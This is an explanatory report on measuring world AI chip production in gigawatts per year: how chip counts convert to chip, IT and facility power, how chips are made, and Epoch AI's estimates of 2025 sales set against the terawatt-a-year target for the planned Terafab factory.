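# World output of AI chips in gigawatts per year, compared with what single planned factories promise

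## What does a gigawatt per year of AI chips mean?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for artificial intelligence work, built into a single package with its own memory. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google also designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. Until recently, people counted these chips in millions of units or in dollars. Since about 2025, companies and analysts have often counted them in gigawatts, meaning the electric power the chips would draw if they all ran at full load at once. The output of a factory or of the whole world can then be measured in gigawatts per year.

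Elon Musk brought the unit to a wider public in March 2026, when he announced Terafab, a joint Tesla and SpaceX chip factory planned for Texas. His goal is to produce one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of chips a year. Musk put current world output at roughly 20 gigawatts a year, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. If both figures measure the same thing, Terafab would produce fifty times as much as all existing factories combined.

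### Power and energy

A watt (W) is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh to reply to a 100-word message. A 10 W lightbulb uses that much in under four minutes. An average American household uses around 29,000 Wh a day, an average draw of about 1,200 W. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, which equals the average draw of about 830,000 such households.

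"A gigawatt of chips" means chips that would together draw a gigawatt of power at full load, regardless of how many hours they run. The "10 W" on the lightbulb's box is the same kind of figure. Running at full load for a year, the chips would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. They would still count as a gigawatt of chips if they sat in a warehouse and used none.

The "per year" refers to the factory's production over a year, not to electricity use. A carmaker could state its output the same way, by adding up the horsepower of every engine it built in a year.

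### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

A data center can run only as many chips as its power supply can support. Nvidia calls power "the ultimate constraint" on AI factories, its name for data centers that do only AI. Power is also slow to arrange. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that land, power and buildings are "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026). A buyer with that lead time has to reserve the site before knowing which chips will go into it. The site's power capacity then stays the same as the chips are replaced. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that one campus in Ohio, where Nvidia has secured 4.25 GW for OpenAI, could see several generations of hardware over 20 years.

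Chip contracts are now measured in gigawatts too. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia announced a 10 GW partnership. A 6 GW deal with Nvidia's rival AMD came weeks later, and PC Perspective's *This 6GW Deal Is Almost NVIDIA Sized* (2025) welcomed the new unit, hoping it would show some users how much power their AI use takes. Sellers also like the unit, because it lets them show how much more they can charge for the same amount of power. According to Nvidia, as reported by SiliconANGLE, a gigawatt of data center brought the company roughly $18 billion with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with Grace Blackwell and about $40 billion with the current Vera Rubin.

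Musk has another reason to measure output in gigawatts. McLeod (2026), in *Musk's Orbital Compute Vision*, points out that power draw can be compared across very different chip designs. Terafab is supposed to make processors for cars and robots as well as satellites, and a count of chips would give small and large ones equal weight.

Although the unit is convenient, a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of computing. Nvidia advertises 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for the generation before it. That is probably a best case, but with even a small part of that gain, a gigawatt of new chips would do much more work than a gigawatt of old ones. Greater efficiency can even lower a factory's measured output. If its chips did the same work on half the power, its output in gigawatts would halve. The figure can also change by a factor of 2.5 depending on whether it counts the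 power of the chips alone, the servers around them or the whole building with its cooling.

### Annual output and installed stock

Gigawatts per year measure a flow, the chips that factories finish in a year, while gigawatts usually measure a stock, all the chips sold up to some date. If the world's factories make 5 GW of chips in one year, 10 GW in the next and 20 GW in the third, the installed stock built up over the three years is 35 GW, less whatever the owners have scrapped.

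A year's output of AI chips is easy to confuse with the cumulative total because output has grown so fast that the latest year makes up a large part of everything ever sold (20 of the 35 GW in the example). The difference is more obvious with cars, since the world has many times more on the road than it builds in a year. SiliconANGLE reports that the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing, were on course to go from about 3 GW of installed Nvidia capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 GW at the end of 2026. Their capacity for 2026 could correctly be reported as either about 5 GW added during the year or 8 GW in total by the end of it.

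Figures of around 20 GW are the most easily confused, because some measure a year's production and others measure a stock, the total at one time. Musk used 20 GW in March 2026 for a year's production. A month earlier, in the long interview *Elon Musk*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had told him that "right now the world has maybe 20-25 gigawatts of compute", which is a stock. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the likely power demand of all AI data centers in 2025 at about 21 GW, also a stock. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centers in the United States alone will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

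Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has since estimated the world's stock of AI chips more carefully. It multiplied the quarterly sales of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. By this estimate, running every chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip is running at full load at the same time.

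Writers confuse yearly chip output with total power capacity when the same number describes both. McLeod describes Terafab's target as roughly fifty times the power consumption of all advanced AI chips "currently in production worldwide". The factor of fifty is right for a year's output, but many readers will take the phrase to mean all the AI chips now in use. S&P Global makes a bigger mistake when it says Terafab would produce a terawatt of computing capacity annually, "doubling the current capacity generated across the US", because this compares a yearly output of chips with a country's electricity supply. The American figure behind the comparison is about half a terawatt, which Musk gave in the interview with Patel as the country's average use. Musk said peak generation is over a terawatt. If all the chips were running, adding a terawatt of them every year would require twice the average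 American power use after one year and four times after two.

Musk made an extravagant prediction in that interview, but he kept annual additions separate from the installed total. When John Collison, Patel's co-host, asked how much AI capacity would be installed on Earth and in space in five years, Musk predicted that the capacity launched into space each year would by then exceed the cumulative total on Earth.

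### How factories make an AI chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 12 inches across for advanced processors. The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, layer by layer. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, small rectangles that each hold one copy. Some dies have fatal flaws, and the share that work is called the yield. Accelerator dies are large, so each wafer gives only dozens of usable ones, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its chip component data. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers it begins processing each month.

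An accelerator needs two kinds of wafer, one of which, the logic wafer, carries the processor. The most advanced logic wafers, called leading-edge, are now those of the 5, 3 and 2 nanometer generations, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's supply. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest layers, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the market for those machines the highest possible score on the standard index of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that a finished 3-nanometer wafer costs around $20,000. It also estimates that the supply of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers available for 2025's accelerators and all other uses was between 3.2 and 3.5 million a year, or a little under 300,000 a month.

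The other kind carries DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer. For AI chips, manufacturers stack DRAM dies to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory. Three firms make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Newer accelerators tend to carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the older H200 has 141. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

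Packaging joins the processor dies to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. Akimitsu puts a single firm's share of this work at close to 90%. Mistakes are expensive because a failed package can waste a good processor die and several good memory stacks.

Interposers are made on wafers too, so analysts also state packaging capacity in wafers per month. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's at 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. These wafers are different from those in a logic fab or a DRAM fab, so a promised number of "wafers a month" is hard to judge without knowing which of the three kinds it refers to.

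The finished package is the accelerator, and the count of annual output includes no later stages of production. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta then mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers and racks, along with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling.

Production takes months. In Epoch AI's model, the logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Many of the chips Nvidia sold in early 2026 therefore used wafers and memory made in 2025, and the number of chips sold in a year will differ from the number made that year.

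### What "capacity" can mean

People use "capacity" for three very different amounts: what the industry sold, what its factories could make with their present mix of products, and what those factories could make if their owners switched them to AI chips.

Sales are the easiest to estimate, because companies publish their revenue and an analyst can divide it by an average price. But sales figures exclude unsold chips. For example, Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, likely meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved.

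The scarcest input limits what the factories can make with their present mix. For 2025, Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. Its components explorer, from May 2026, gives a lower share for packaging, 80 to 85%, after TSMC expanded its lines during 2025. On either figure, the factories had little room to make more accelerators that year, however many processor dies TSMC could have supplied. Sales are close to capacity in this sense when buyers want more than the industry can deliver. That was the case in August 2026, when Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year and said that its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling.

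Converting factories to AI chips would raise the maximum output. AI processors use 12% of leading-edge wafers, while most go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI notes that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, without waiting for a new fab. If they got all the wafers, they could make roughly eight times as many processor dies, but the extra dies would be useless without matching memory and packaging. Supplying those would mean moving DRAM production from ordinary memory to HBM and building new packaging lines. Epoch AI also warns that the unassigned part of its supply estimates combines wafers for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm with unused capacity and model errors, so the other 88% can't be treated as idle. An estimate of capacity in this sense is a scenario that depends on how much phone and computer production one assumes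 AI chips would displace.

This report compares the power of all the AI chips made worldwide in a year with the power of those that a single planned factory is meant to make in a year. According to Electrek (2026), SpaceX's stock-market filing gives Terafab's goal as "one terawatt of compute hardware each year". That is 1,000 GW, compared with the roughly 20 GW that Musk gave for the world.

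## How is a number of chips converted into gigawatts?

The conversion from chips to gigawatts has three steps, and a published figure may stop at any of them:

- Chip-level power = number of chips × rated power of one chip
- IT power = chip-level power × overhead for servers and networking
- Facility power = IT power × power usage effectiveness (PUE), the overhead for cooling and electrical losses

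### Rated power

A chip's rated power is its thermal design power, or TDP, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. Engineers use it to size the cooling and wiring. Chips at work usually draw less than their TDP, which Nvidia defines as a planning figure, "not a prediction of observed workload power".

Epoch AI's table of chip sales lists a power rating of 700 W for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, the B200 is rated at 1,200 W and the B300 at 1,400 W. AMD's MI355X is also rated at 1,400 W. Google's TPU v7 is rated at 960 W, Huawei's Ascend 910C at 700 W and Amazon's Trainium2 at 500 W.

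Rubin, the Nvidia chip that entered full production in 2026, is rated at up to 2,300 W, more than three times the H100's rating, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says Nvidia raised the figure from 1,800 W. Chu and colleagues explain that both figures are still in use, as two settings of the same chip. "Max-P" allows 2,300 W for the highest speed, and "Max-Q" limits the chip to 1,800 W, where Nvidia believes it does the most work per watt.

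The chip count can also be wrong. Each Blackwell package contains two processor dies, and people sometimes count dies instead of packages. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, Jensen Huang did so when he spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025. If all of them were B200s, at 1,200 W per package, the three million packages would come to 3.6 GW, but multiplying 1,200 W by six million would give 7.2 GW. The name "GB200" can also cause miscounts, because Nvidia uses it for a unit of two B200s and one ordinary processor. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s.

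### From the chip to the building

An accelerator shares its server with ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips. The servers need switches to connect them, and other machines to manage them. All of this is IT equipment. The building also uses power for cooling and lighting, and loses some on the way to the racks.

Epoch AI estimated the power overhead at each layer for the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 B200s. At full load, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside them. Switches and management machines add 14% to that, and the building adds another 40% to the total (a PUE of 1.4). The facility therefore draws 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 times as much power as the chips, which account for about 41% of its use. Epoch AI uses a rounded multiplier of 2.5 to estimate the power needed for all the AI chips ever sold.

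One million B300s at 1,400 W each come to 1.4 GW at chip level. Multiplying by 1.74 for servers and networking (1.53 × 1.14) gives 2.4 GW of IT power, and multiplying that by a PUE of 1.4 for the building gives about 3.4 GW. Applying the round multiplier of 2.5 to the chip-level figure instead gives 3.5 GW. The table also shows how many B300s one gigawatt can power.

| Power counted | One million B300s | B300s in 1 GW |
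|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4 GW | 714,000 |
| IT equipment (× 1.74) | 2.4 GW | 410,000 |
| Facility, PUE of 1.2 | 2.9 GW | 341,000 |
| Facility, PUE of 1.4 | 3.4 GW | 293,000 |
| Facility, round multiplier of 2.5 | 3.5 GW | 286,000 |

An ordinary PUE compares a data center's total energy use over a year with the energy used by its computing equipment. Converting chips into gigawatts requires the ratio at full load, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE and expects to be slightly higher because hot summer days need more cooling. However, Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 is an average of two published PUEs that are not clearly peak figures: 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW, and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis for AI sites. The right PUE also depends on who runs the building, and 1.4 may be a little low for a rented data center.

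A PUE (facility power divided by IT power) of 1.4 is too high for the largest cloud companies. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, and Epoch AI now assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon. It still uses 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence about a site. With a PUE of 1.2, the chip-to-facility multiplier falls from 2.44 to 2.1, which is probably the better value for TPUs and Trainiums, since Google and Amazon run most of them in their own buildings. Across the 96 data centers in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3, which would make the multiplier about 2.3.

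Epoch AI has used lower multipliers elsewhere, so 2.5 is at the top of its own range. Its *Estimation*, the documentation for an older database of computing clusters, multiplies a factor of 1.82 for everything in and around an H100 server by a PUE of 1.14, the 2023 average for specialized AI data centers, to get 2.1. Its *AI Chip Sales* puts a data center's draw at "roughly twice" the total TDP of its chips.

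PUE may also fall as cooling changes. Most operators of Blackwell chips design for water at 20 to 30°C, which often requires chillers, machines that cool water with compressors, as a refrigerator does. Rubin racks can take water at 45°C, which many sites can supply using only outside air, fans and pumps. Chu and colleagues expect a gradual change because Blackwell racks already accept water above 40°C and a few operators have removed their chillers. In Nvidia's examples, a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona would need it for much of the year.

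### Checking the multiplier against a rack

Dividing a rack's published power by the power of its chips gives the server factor. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* gives the rack's rating as 132 kW. The rack's 72 chips account for 86.4 kW of that, so the factor is 1.53, the same as Epoch AI's. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI also worked from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72. The same calculation gives a lower factor for newer racks.

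Nvidia rates a Rubin rack at 227 kW on the Max-P setting. Its 72 chips account for 165.6 kW of that, so the server factor is 1.37. Chu and colleagues put Blackwell racks at 120 to 140 kW. If a B300 rack draws 140 kW, its server factor is 1.39.

One reason for the drop is that the newer boards share power between components, so the rack never has to supply the maximum for every part at once. On a Rubin board, two AI chips and an ordinary processor share 4,800 W. When both AI chips run at 2,300 W each, the processor gets the remaining 200 W and can speed up only if they slow down.

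With a server factor of 1.37, the full multiplier for Rubin is about 2.2 at a PUE of 1.4 and 1.9 at a PUE of 1.2. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* supports the lower value. It fits 1,152 Rubin chips, or 16 racks, into a 5 MW power envelope, which is 4.3 kW per chip, or 1.9 times the chip's rating, assuming the envelope includes the cooling equipment that Supermicro supplies with the racks. The 2.5 multiplier is then roughly 15 to 30% too high for Rubin. It is probably too high for the B300 as well, so the million chips in the example may need closer to 3 GW than 3.5 GW.

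Satellite images provide a rougher check on IT power. Epoch AI counts the fans and cooling units outside a data center, estimates how much heat they can remove and infers the IT power from that. At sites where it had another estimate, for example from the number of chips, the cooling method gave between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI had adjusted its cooling model using the same reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than an independent test would give. Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

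### How many chips fill a 1 GW site

Dividing a site's power by the power per chip gives the number of chips, provided both figures cover the same equipment. A site with 1 GW of facility power can run 286,000 B300s at 3.5 kW each. If the 1 GW refers to IT power, the site can run 410,000.

Even a single database can change which measure of power it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that several sites would pass 1 GW of facility power, the measure it tracked, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) instead ranks sites by IT power. The Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, ranks first with 1,037 MW. At Epoch AI's usual PUE for Amazon, the site's facility power would be about 1,240 MW.

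Estimates of how many Rubin chips a 1 GW site can hold differ by more than a factor of two. With the 2.5 multiplier, each chip needs 5.75 kW, so the site holds 174,000. Supermicro's layout, repeated 200 times to reach 1 GW, would hold 230,000. Nvidia advertises 40,000 chips in a 100 MW data center, which is 400,000 per gigawatt.

Nvidia gets the highest number, 400,000 chips per gigawatt, by assuming that the chips won't all need full power at once. Its MaxLPS system, which combines a site design with power management software, moves unused power from one group of racks to another. Nvidia says this allows up to 40% more chips on the same site power. At their full 227 kW rating, though, the racks for 400,000 chips would draw 1.26 GW before any cooling, so a 1 GW site might house that many chips but couldn't run them all at full power at once. Annual output in gigawatts is based on full load,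 so the lower chip counts match it.

### Chips without a data center

Terafab is supposed to supply chips for cars, robots and satellites, and the 2.5 multiplier fits none of these uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory makes a million car chips rated at 100 W each, or 0.1 GW in total. The multiplier would raise this to 0.25 GW by adding network switches, management machines and a building's cooling plant, none of which a car contains. A car's other electronics and their cooling do use some power, but that needs a separate estimate.

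Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's sales excludes chips for self-driving cars. Comparing its world total with Terafab's whole output would therefore include car chips only in Terafab's figure.

AI chips on satellites still need processors, memory and network links, so some of the server overhead remains. Satellites have no air to carry heat away, so they lose it through radiators, panels that give off heat as infrared light. The pumps that bring heat to the radiators use some power, but there are no chillers. If the cooling overhead fell to zero and everything else stayed as in a GB200 rack, the multiplier would be 1.74. A million B300s would then need 2.4 GW from solar panels, compared with about 3.4 GW for a data center on the ground.

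The number of chips in Terafab's target of a terawatt a year depends on what the terawatt includes. It equals 714 million B300-class chips if it includes only the power of the chips themselves, 410 million if it includes all IT power, and 286 million if it includes all the power used by data centers on the ground, at 2.5 times chip power.

### Why a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of computing

The usual unit for computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate. These operations are arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that AI companies now use widely for both training and running models. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of them a second. Its data sheet lists twice that rate, but Epoch AI doesn't count the higher figure because it depends on skipping zeros in the data.

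The table combines Epoch AI's figures with Rubin's speed from Nvidia and its 2,300 W rating. All the gigawatts in it are chip-level.

| Chip | Rated power | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, per watt | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.8 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 2.8 | 1 | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 4.2 | 2.53 | 2.1 million |
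| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 3.6 | 2.53 | 1.8 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,300 W | 7.6 | 8.84 | 3.8 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 960 W | 4.8 | 2.33 | 2.4 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 2.7 | 0.67 | 1.3 million |

If each chip needs 2.5 times its rated power, a 1 GW site can hold 333,000 B200s or 174,000 Rubins. Each B200 equals 2.53 H100s in computing capacity, so the B200s provide about 840,000 H100-equivalents. The Rubins provide 1.54 million, almost twice as much from about half as many chips. With Supermicro's denser layout, the Rubin site would reach two million.

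Real sites also differ in computing capacity per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle has the most IT power of any AI data center but only the third-most computing capacity, 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or 57% more computing capacity per gigawatt than New Carlisle.

The B300 performs 8-bit operations at the same rate as the B200, but its rated power is 17% higher. If a factory switched from making a million B200s to making a million B300s, its output would rise from 1.2 GW to 1.4 GW with no gain in H100-equivalents. The extra power does bring more memory and, as Chu and colleagues report, 50% more speed in a 4-bit format.

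A starker example is the H20, a heavily downgraded relative of the H100 that Nvidia made for China while US export rules allowed it. Epoch AI lists it at 400 W and 0.15 H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt of H20s provides about 370,000 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt of H100s provides nearly four times as many.

H100-equivalents also have limits, because chips don't improve equally at everything. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit operations per watt rose 2.7 times. In the older 16-bit format, the H100 performed up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Rubin's published speed works out to 1.7 trillion, a gain of only about a quarter in roughly four years. At the 40% annual improvement Epoch AI measured for this format, the figure would have nearly quadrupled.

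How fast a chip runs a model also depends on how fast memory and the links between chips can deliver data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Nvidia advertises that Rubin racks produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as GB200 racks, based on one model and one pattern of use. Rubin racks perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per watt of rack power. Either figure may be the right one for some buyer, but a total in gigawatts does not reflect either gain.

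The same chips can count as more or fewer gigawatts depending on a software setting. Chu and colleagues estimate that switching Rubin from the Max-Q setting to Max-P raises a rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. A factory's yearly output of a million Rubins could count as 1.8 GW at Max-Q or 2.3 GW at Max-P.

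## How many gigawatts of AI chips does the world make in a year?

Chip designers sold about 7.5 GW of AI chips in 2025, up from 3.9 GW in 2024, counting only the rated power of the chips. With the servers, networking and cooling needed to run them, the 2025 chips would draw about 19 GW, roughly the peak electricity demand of the Netherlands. Sales in 2026 will probably be between 13 and 17 GW of chips.

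These totals measure sales, not production, and are based on Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips of each model the designers sold each quarter.

### From revenue to chip counts

Companies that design AI chips seldom disclose how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number, using a different method for each company. Its estimates cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and now Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer.

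Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many AI chips the company sells. Nvidia reports its data center computing revenue every quarter, and it totaled $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, for example that Blackwell chips made up "nearly 70%" of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. In the third quarter of 2025, about $23 billion of B300 revenue at roughly $43,000 per chip works out to 541,000 chips.

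The price is the hardest part to estimate, because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip than chips alone. Press and analyst reports of the H100's price ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Jensen Huang narrowed that range in late 2025 when he said Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, around 65% of it from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that revenue to Google. Since TPUs have no public price, Epoch AI estimates what each one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. A TPU v7 costs around $5,000 to make, so at a gross margin near 60% Google pays about $12,000. One research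 firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending buys 50% more chips.

AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. It has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the rest from executives' comments and launch dates. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' unit counts. Cambricon publishes its total unit sales, from which Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 cheap chips for small devices, leaving 110,000 AI accelerators in 2025.

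Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, so there is no sales revenue to divide. In February 2026 it disclosed that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI spreads that number over 2024 and 2025 using an analyst's chart of production.

### The total by designer

The table below adds up the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data, in gigawatts of chip-level power. It covers Nvidia's sales to October 26, 2025, Google's to November 2 and AMD's to the end of September. The last column fills in the missing weeks by assuming that each company kept up its average quarterly growth since early 2024. Epoch AI used the same assumption to estimate the installed stock.

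| Designer | 2024 | January to September 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.50 | 3.32 | 4.83 |
| Google | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Amazon | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Huawei | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| AMD | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Total with Amazon's later count | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| The same at facility level (× 2.5) | 9.7 | 12.9 | 18.7 |

Quarterly output rose from 0.7 GW at the start of 2024 to 1.3 GW at the end of that year and 2.1 GW in the third quarter of 2025. Under the growth rule, fourth-quarter output is 2.4 GW. If Nvidia and Google instead kept selling at their October pace and AMD matched its third-quarter sales, fourth-quarter output would be 2.2 GW, and the total for the year would be 0.2 GW lower.

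The Amazon row is out of date. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million on March 23, 2026, after Amazon's disclosure. It now places about 300,000 of them in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. At 500 W per chip, that lowers Amazon's 2025 output from 1.0 GW to 0.55 GW and the world total to 7.5 GW. Cambricon's chips add less than 0.06 GW, even if they draw 500 W each.

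### How far off the total could be

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, but the width depends on the chip's designer. The interval for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 is 461,000 to 638,000 chips, while the interval for Google's TPU v7, which had just entered production, is 24,000 to 78,000.

The world total is more certain than most of its parts, because Nvidia accounts for almost two-thirds of it and Epoch AI has the most evidence about Nvidia. Nvidia's output for January to September 2025 would be 2.8 GW instead of 3.3 GW if every true value were at the bottom of its estimated interval, and 3.9 GW if every true value were at the top.

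Nvidia's own counts through October 2025, given by Huang, were four million Hopper chips and three million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million, and it has not fully explained the difference. Using Nvidia's numbers instead would remove 0.2 GW of Hopper chips and add about 0.6 GW of Blackwells. The net gain of 0.4 GW would fall mostly in 2025, when Nvidia sold most of its Blackwells.

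Epoch AI has said that it is least confident about Amazon. The March revision showed that its estimate before the disclosure was 1.8 times too high. Epoch AI had based that estimate on satellite images of two big Amazon campuses and guesses about their share of all Trainium chips. The revised count is still uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and it leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Early that year, Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025. The table above also adds no power for the first Trainium and its sister chip, Inferentia, because Epoch AI lists no power rating for them. Amazon may have deployed between 200,000 and a million of these two chips combined in 2024.

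Huawei's output is nearly as uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled", and analysts disagree about both the number of chips and the mix of models. SemiAnalysis's 2025 projection of 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 of the stronger 910Cs comes to 0.52 GW, and Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 of each comes to 0.39 GW. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 chips, which is at most 0.14 GW. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had been using processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. Using the lowest figure would cut the world total by only 5%.

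The estimates also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI believes that these together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because a company selling on AMD's scale would be hard to miss. Their share measured in watts could be somewhat different. A correction to the Huawei count would likely lower the total, but most other likely corrections would raise it, so the true figure for 2025 may be closer to 8 GW than to 7.5 GW.

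### Checking the sum against the installed stock

Epoch AI estimated that the stock of AI chips installed at the end of 2025 came to 30 GW of facility power, while the January sales table gives about 33 GW. The table puts sales at 1.4 GW for 2022 and 2023 combined, 4.0 GW for 2024 and 7.9 GW for 2025. These add up to 13.3 GW at chip level, which is multiplied by 2.5 to get facility power.

Part of the gap exists because the figures use different versions of the data. The 30 GW estimate dates from January 16, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On January 29, Epoch AI revised its model of TPU sales, which raised the number of TPUs by 5% and shifted sales toward newer TPUs that draw more power. But all the TPUs in the table total only about 2.2 GW at chip level, so the revision probably explains less than 1 GW of the gap at facility level.

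The fourth quarter of 2025 probably matters more. Counting only the fourth-quarter sales listed in the January table, 0.9 GW instead of 2.4 GW, gives a stock of 29.6 GW. Epoch AI extrapolated that quarter for its estimate, so it must have counted more than the listed sales, but a smaller extrapolation and some rounding would close most of the gap. The lower Trainium count would bring the table's 33 GW down to 32 GW.

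The stock estimate also shows how easy it is to confuse the two measures of power. On January 8, when the sales database came out, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips' draw at over 10 GW before the overheads of servers and data centers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the same number as the power the hardware "collectively requires", without mentioning the overheads. Epoch AI published the 30 GW figure eight days later, so a reader who saw both numbers could have wrongly concluded that the world's AI hardware had tripled in that time.

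On the January table's numbers, sales in 2025 alone make up about 60% of all the chip power sold since 2022.

### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

Output in watts roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a much higher growth rate for computing capacity, 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI calculated this rate by fitting an exponential trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since 2022.

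Some of the difference arises because the fit includes 2023, when the first H100s arrived in volume and capacity additions grew about sixfold. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated growth since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year, which means the capacity sold per quarter now doubles every nine months instead of every seven. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

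The two measures still differ when they cover the same months. The next table uses the January data and excludes the early Amazon chips that have no power rating.

| | January to September 2024 | January to September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 5.2 million | 7.7 million | 1.47× |
| Average rated power | 514 W | 715 W | 1.39× |
| Chip-level power | 2.7 GW | 5.5 GW | 2.05× |
| H100-equivalents per GW | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.45× |
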